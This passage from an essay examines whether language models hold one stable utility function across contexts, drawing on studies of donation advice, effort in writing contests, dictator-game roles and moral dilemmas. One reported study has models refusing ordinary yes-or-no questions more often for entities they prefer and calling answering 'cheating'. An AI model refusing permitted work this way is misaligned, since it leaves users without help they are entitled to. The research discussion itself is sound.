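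Separate utility tables for each context always fit the training choices at least as well as one shared table, so only held-out choices provide a fair comparison. If the contexts share a utility, the shared table should usually predict those choices slightly better, since it has fewer numbers to estimate from the same data. To see how large a difference can arise by chance, the researcher can randomly split the choices from one context in half and treat the halves as two contexts. Treating two paraphrases of one prompt as two contexts shows how much the wording alone matters.

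A utility table fitted in one context can predict most choices in another even when the utilities have changed. The woman with the umbrella starts taking it at a one in three chance of rain on ordinary days and at one in eight on the day of an interview. If a researcher asks about 21 probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, at intervals of 5, her choices on the two days differ only at 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. A table fitted on ordinary days therefore predicts 17 of her 21 interview-day choices, or 81 percent, although being soaked is far worse for her on that day. The informative questions are those on which tables fitted separately to each context give different predictions.

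A harder test is to fit a table to all contexts but one, then predict the majority choices in the one left out. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, because a deployed model is constantly used in contexts that nobody has tested.

### Telling a new utility from a new belief

If separate tables predict better, the researcher compares ratios of utility differences within a state to find out what changed. Unlike the raw entries, these ratios don't depend on a table's scale or zeros.

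In the flood example, a northern flood makes plan a better than b by 4, b better than c by 5, and c better than d by 1. A southern flood reverses the order, with differences of 1, 5 and 4. The following table shows the chance of a northern flood at which the model would switch between neighboring plans if one thing changed when it spoke as the mayor.

| Change when speaking as mayor | a over b | b over c | c over d |
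|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| More noise | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model acts on half the stated odds of a northern flood | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| Orchard is worth twice as much | 11% | 50% | 80% |

More noise brings every choice rate closer to one half but doesn't change the switching points. Halving the odds moves every switching point but leaves the ratios within the northern column at 4:5:1. Doubling the value of the orchard changes the first of these ratios from 4:5 to 8:5.

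A changed ratio within a column is therefore the best sign that the utility has changed, because neither more noise nor multiplied odds can produce it. It isn't conclusive, since the new context may have changed what the model assumes about a state that the prompt only partly describes. If a whole column changes by the same factor, we still can't tell whether the model's beliefs or its utility changed.

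### When the context becomes part of the outcome

One can always keep a single utility by counting the loss of the orchard as an adviser and its loss as a mayor as different outcomes. But if every outcome is labeled with its context, that utility is only a list of the separate utilities for each context, and it fits any choices that they fit.

Taken further, this reply lets a utility function fit any set of choices. If we label each outcome with the exact prompt and run in which it appeared, we can assign a utility of 1 to each chosen option and 0 to each rejected one. Every choice then maximizes utility, even if the model picked at random. But we can't use this function to predict the model's choice on the next prompt, because the outcomes there will have new labels with no utilities assigned to them.

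Including the context in the outcome is sometimes justified. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of one-shot games between anonymous players, describes experiments suggesting that people's preferences depend on the words for the available actions. A person may refuse an option called "betray" but accept one with the same payoffs called "B". If she cares about not being someone who betrays others, the label belongs in the description of the outcome.

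Before the test, the researcher has to specify the outcomes and list the features of the context that may affect their utility. For example, the list might include whether the answer is public, but not whether the village has an English or a French name. If the name turns out to affect the choices, they are evidence against a single utility function. The researcher can legitimately add the name to the list afterwards only if the new list is then tested on new choices.

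Restricting how the features can affect utility also helps. Three yes-or-no features give eight contexts, so a separate utility in each would need eight numbers for every outcome. If each feature instead adds a fixed amount to an outcome's utility, each outcome needs only four numbers, a baseline and one for each feature. The utilities in four well-chosen contexts then predict those in the other four, so the model's choices there can contradict the utility even though it depends on context.

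### From stated preferences to advice

Published experiments compare contexts more loosely than this. The closest comparison keeps the same things at stake and changes only the question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities they preferred, for all 2,556 pairs from a list of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to donate to. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

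Rank correlations compare only the order of the utilities, not the ratios of their differences. If one context gives three entities utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0, the rank correlation is 1. Yet a model offered either the middle entity for certain or an even chance of the best or the worst would choose the middle entity in the first context and the gamble in the second. Offering such gambles in both contexts would better test whether the utility is the same.

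The models also divided 100,000 dollars among 36 of the entities, and the amounts had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the models' preferences. If a model valued each additional dollar to an entity equally, it would give everything to the best one. Correlations this high would then be impossible, so the models must have spread the money. They may value the first dollars to each entity more than later ones, or value an even spread for its own sake. Either would be a feature of their utility that the pairwise questions don't measure.

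All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less. One utility can explain this if declining is a third option with a value of its own. Write x and y for the exponentials of the two entities' utilities divided by the noise level τ, and z for the same quantity for declining. Under the logistic rule, the average number of refusals before the model gives an answer is

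z / (x + y).

Suppose z is 10, and x and y are each 4 for a liked entity and 1 for a disliked one. The model refuses 1.25 times on average when it likes both entities, 2 times when it likes one, and 5 times when it likes neither. The second disliked entity adds more refusals than the first. Slama and colleagues found this pattern in every model, which supports the idea that the same preferences apply in both contexts.

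This agreement did not hold on another task, in which the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage of text after being told that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, though for one of them accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. Two others showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy. Model D tended to be less accurate when it preferred the entity, significantly so in one of the two sets of questions.

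Model D also refused these questions more often when it preferred the entity (rank correlation −0.54), although it had refused donation advice more often when it liked the entity less. More noise would weaken a relationship but not reverse it. No utility that depends only on which entity benefits, with a fixed value for declining, can produce both patterns. The difference might come from how the model saw the user's competition, since the models sometimes described answering as cheating when they refused this task.

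Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may outweigh preferences about who gets the money, or the preferences may be learned associations that affect little besides the model's answers about what it prefers. The first explanation is compatible with a single utility function with one part for helping the user and another for which entity benefits. If it is right, preferences between entities should reappear whenever both options help the user equally. Donation advice fits this prediction, but it also fits the second explanation, because asking which charity to recommend is close to asking which one the model prefers. A better test would have the model choose between two equally helpful actions that benefit different entities, without asking it to judge those entities.

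### Does the model try harder for what it prefers?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. It predicts held-out choices accurately, but it uses a separate fit for each kind of outcome, so the predictions show consistency only within each kind. To test the preferences in a new context, it uses essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese written by the same seven models.

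Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One prompt in each pair named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, such as saving a thousand people, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which entry was better, without knowing which outcome went with each.

Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. More than half of the pairs were ties, but the judges could detect real changes, as these comparisons show:

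| Text tested | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make its best effort | Given the ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no sponsor or cause named | 40.5% |

A single utility function could still explain these results. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 50 to 77 percent, as the second row suggests for a contest against an ordinary entry. If funding the preferred outcome has a utility of 10 and funding the other has a utility of 1, extra effort adds 2.7 to expected utility in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If effort has no disutility, the model should make its best effort in both cases. If the disutility is more than 2.7, it should make no extra effort in either. Its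 effort should differ between the cases only if the disutility is between 0.27 and 2.7.

The experiment makes the first possibility unlikely, because an instruction to try harder produced better texts than the ordinary ones, while texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. It remains possible that effort has a high disutility or that the model's beliefs changed. If the model thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the sponsor exists, the gains fall to 0.027 and 0.0027, while the utilities stay the same.

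The model does poor work for harmful causes, so what the sponsor would fund has some effect on its behavior. That makes it less plausible that the model completely disbelieves what it is told about the sponsor, but training to avoid harmful requests could have the same effect whatever the model believes. The results therefore show only that the fitted utilities failed to predict behavior in a context where people would expect them to matter, not that the utility changed.

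The failure may also mean that these models don't choose how well they write. A researcher could make effort an explicit choice by letting the model decide whether to give up a stated number of points for a second round to revise its entry. If it chose to revise more often for outcomes it preferred, its preferences would guide its choices in this context even though they do not change how well it writes.

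### Players, advisers and other people's motives

Economic games let a researcher change the model's role while keeping the sums of money fixed. In the dictator game, one player divides a pot, and the other cannot punish a low offer. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this game to ten open models. Some prompts addressed the model directly as a player, others described the game from outside and asked the model to act as Player A, and others asked it to advise Player A. The table shows the estimated share of the pot offered to the other player when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

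| Model | Adviser | Player, addressed directly | Player A, described from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences are consistent, but for some of the models the role made a very large difference. They describe the preferences with a utility function based on one by Fehr and Schmidt. If a player offers a share x of the pot, its utility is

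(1 − x) − α max(1 − 2x, 0) − β max(2x − 1, 0),

where α measures how much the player dislikes keeping more than half, and β how much it dislikes keeping less than half. For offers below one half, the utility equals

(1 − α) + (2α − 1)x.

This rises with x if α is above one half and falls if α is below it. Without noise, the player therefore offers either half of the pot or nothing. Raising α from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the player from one offer to the other, so a tiny change in utility can cause a large change in behavior. Someone who measured a role's effect only by the change in offers would miss this.

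A change in α alone cannot explain Mistral Small 3.1's offers. At the noise level Cook and colleagues estimated for this model, even a completely selfish player would offer about 16 percent on average, because random errors can only push an offer up from zero. As an adviser, the model offered 1 percent. So if α changed, the noise must also have been lower or, equivalently, money must have mattered more.

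The role might also have changed whose utility the model was using. An adviser who wants the client to earn as much as possible will recommend keeping everything, even if the adviser would share the pot when playing for themselves. An outcome utility can represent both attitudes only if the outcomes specify who gets the money and on whose behalf the model is acting. Lawyers and doctors also act differently for others than for themselves, so it seems reasonable to include whom the model is acting for among the features listed in advance.

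A mistaken belief could explain some of the even splits. Phi 4's explanation for one offer was that offers of around 40 to 50 percent are "commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the offer is rejected. In this dictator game, the first player keeps the whole pot if the other rejects. Suppose a selfish player confuses the two games and thinks that an offer of a fraction x of the pot, up to one half, has a 2x chance of being accepted. Its expected share is then 2x(1 − x), which is highest at x = ½, so it would split the pot evenly without caring about fairness.

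In another game, the first player divides the pot and the second chooses which share to take, so both selfish and fair first players should split it evenly. All the models tested made offers near one half, and the role changed those offers only slightly, so the shifts in the dictator game are unlikely to be a general effect of changing the prompt.

When Cook and colleagues also disguised the social setting, for example by presenting the division as a currency exchange, the models moved toward keeping more. This supports a change in utility only if the exchange still affected another person in the same way. If the new description left out the person who would lose, the models were choosing between different outcomes. In a more complex job-search task, Cook and colleagues found that some responses suggested inconsistent preferences within the task itself, even without a comparison to the games.

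In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare answers across more of these changes at once. They gave models 23 general questions about principles, each in ten paraphrases, followed by specific cases. The share of answers favoring a principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions.

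Some of that difference could be noise. If a model favored a principle half the time in both settings and the researcher collected ten answers in each, the shares of answers favoring it would differ by 0.18 on average. Other differences arise because something besides the context has changed.

In one example, GPT said that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It also steered a car into one pedestrian to save five, but refused to steer into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from its stated principle. However, a fixed utility function can produce all three answers if it counts a death caused by swerving as k times as bad as a death caused by staying on course, with k between 2.5 and 5. Swerving into one person requires k to be below 5, and refusing to hit two requires k to be above 2.5. The larger number of deaths from swerving can therefore explain the refusal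 without a change in utility.

In another example, GPT played Peter and chose the more attractive of two possible partners, then played Kate and chose the one with the higher income. Since the general question was about what people prioritize, GPT may have been predicting what Peter and Kate would choose. The difference would then reflect a belief about men and women, perhaps a stereotype, and not a change in GPT's own preferences. GPT's stated reasons included compatibility but not gender, so asking a model which features of a context affected its choice can't replace varying them one at a time.

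A third example asks why someone who contributes 5 percent less than others wants an equal bonus. GPT's explanation was selfish motives when the person was a colleague, but the difficulty of measuring performance when the person was "you". This is a double standard in explaining behavior, which a utility table can't represent because neither answer is a choice between acts.

### When models may answer "it depends"

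The form of the question can change the result even when the options stay the same. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions with the values they favored in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, agreement varied widely. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, agreement rose. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

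The model's utilities may be the same in these two versions. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, so the second version removes comparisons on which the model has no firm preference. Forced answers to those comparisons may depend on wording or option order, and they add noise to the ranking.

When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models almost never took a side. If a model gives a definite answer to 5 percent of the dilemmas, that leaves 150 choices for ranking 16 values, which form 120 pairs. A low correlation would then be weak evidence that the model's preferences differ between the two tasks.

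Whether more capable models appeared to act more consistently on their values also depended on the answer format. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models showed better agreement (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When every answer was forced, there was no significant relationship.

We should expect some disagreement between abstract rankings and choices in dilemmas even if a model's utility is perfectly stable. Suppose the model gives truthfulness twice as much weight as privacy. It will rank truthfulness higher in the abstract, but it should still tell a lie that sacrifices 1 unit of truthfulness if telling the truth would sacrifice 3 units of privacy. Choices in the dilemmas depend on how much of one value is worth how much of another, which a ranking doesn't specify.

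This may be one reason reminding the models of their own rankings did not reliably help. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent with their rankings, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Instructions that gave trade-offs instead of an order would better test whether a model can apply its stated values in a new context.

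### Values or a summary of behavior?

Mazeika and colleagues describe coherent preferences as evidence of value systems inside the models. The argument has some force, because random answers would hardly ever produce a ranking of hundreds of outcomes with so few cycles. Something in the model must produce that ranking. If the same ranking also predicts choices in many contexts not used to fit it, whatever produces it must persist across those contexts.

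A model can rank outcomes coherently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highly. People usually write that saving a human matters more than saving a cockroach, and a model that has learned what people write can give a coherent ranking whenever someone asks for one, even if nothing else it does depends on that ranking. This explanation accounts well for the donation advice and for the absence of any effect on writing quality.

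Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem shows only that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, not that the agent does so. They compare such an agent to a bank machine, which one can represent as a human teller who never tires.

Their other example is Sherlock Holmes. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behavior, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old desires. Stating the probabilities doesn't solve this, because Holmes could keep his old rankings whatever probabilities are stated.

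Meacham and Weisberg answer the objection that a desire with no influence on any of Holmes's choices isn't really his. They reply that it adds an assumption about how desires relate to preferences, which the theorem does not supply. If the assumption is a claim about psychology, it needs evidence, and they think the evidence is against it. If it is only a definition, the "desires" it defines may not be the ones anybody is interested in. They also point out that beliefs and desires are connected to many things besides choice, such as fear, anger and memory. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

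The argument shows that a fitted table alone is not enough to infer a model's values. It doesn't show that choices are poor evidence of values, and the point about other connections suggests how to get better evidence. If a model values an outcome, that should affect its advice, refusals, plans and effort, as well as its answers to direct questions. Each is a separate test, which a table that only summarizes one kind of answer could fail.

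Treating the table as a summary of behavior also requires showing that it fits the behavior. Meacham and Weisberg observe in a footnote that people who doubt that theoretical entities are real must still justify using them by how well they account for the evidence. If a table predicts a model's answers about donations but not its behavior as an agent, it summarizes only the answers, whatever one believes about the model's inner life.

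In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham doubts that utility functions are even useful summaries. She draws on Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of context and wording, and weak ones, which are averages over many trials and can reverse when conditions change. She proposes describing a model by its probabilities of moving from each state to the next, with the state including the whole conversation so far.

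Combining runs from different contexts can make opposite preferences look like one slight preference. Suppose a model chooses a over b in 88 percent of runs in half of the contexts, and in 27 percent of runs in the other half. Across all runs it chooses a about 58 percent of the time, so a shared utility table would show a slight preference for a, which the model doesn't have in any context. This is a good reason to fit a separate table for each context before trusting a shared one.

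Two of her other reasons are weaker. She points out that models answer at random to some extent, but the logistic rule lets a fixed utility produce random answers. A reader made a similar objection to her post, arguing that the real obstacle is training on scattered pieces of text instead of complete sequences of actions by a rational agent. She also notes that there are too many possible states to list, but her own proposal has the same problem. A separate set of probabilities for every state can describe any behavior and, like a separate utility for every prompt, predicts nothing about unobserved states. A utility function is useful when it lets a researcher ignore most of the differences between states.

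How far one can ignore them depends on which changes of context count as "reasonable" in Paleka's definition. Rewording the flood prompt is surely reasonable. Asking the model to act for a client with different interests may not be, since an agent with stable values could then choose differently. So to call a preference strong, one must use the same list of features that are allowed to affect the choice, and draw it up in advance.

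Experiments that change a model's internal activity could provide evidence that its choices alone cannot. Cook and colleagues altered models' activity along directions associated with particular concepts, which shifted their choices in the dictator game toward keeping more money. If one internal quantity represents concern for fairness, changing it should also shift choices about fairness in other games and roles, by amounts that a single utility function predicts. Steering had less consistent effects in the job-search task, but that task mainly concerns patience. A fairer comparison would apply the same internal change when the model plays the dictator game, when it gives advice, and when it divides money under a different description.
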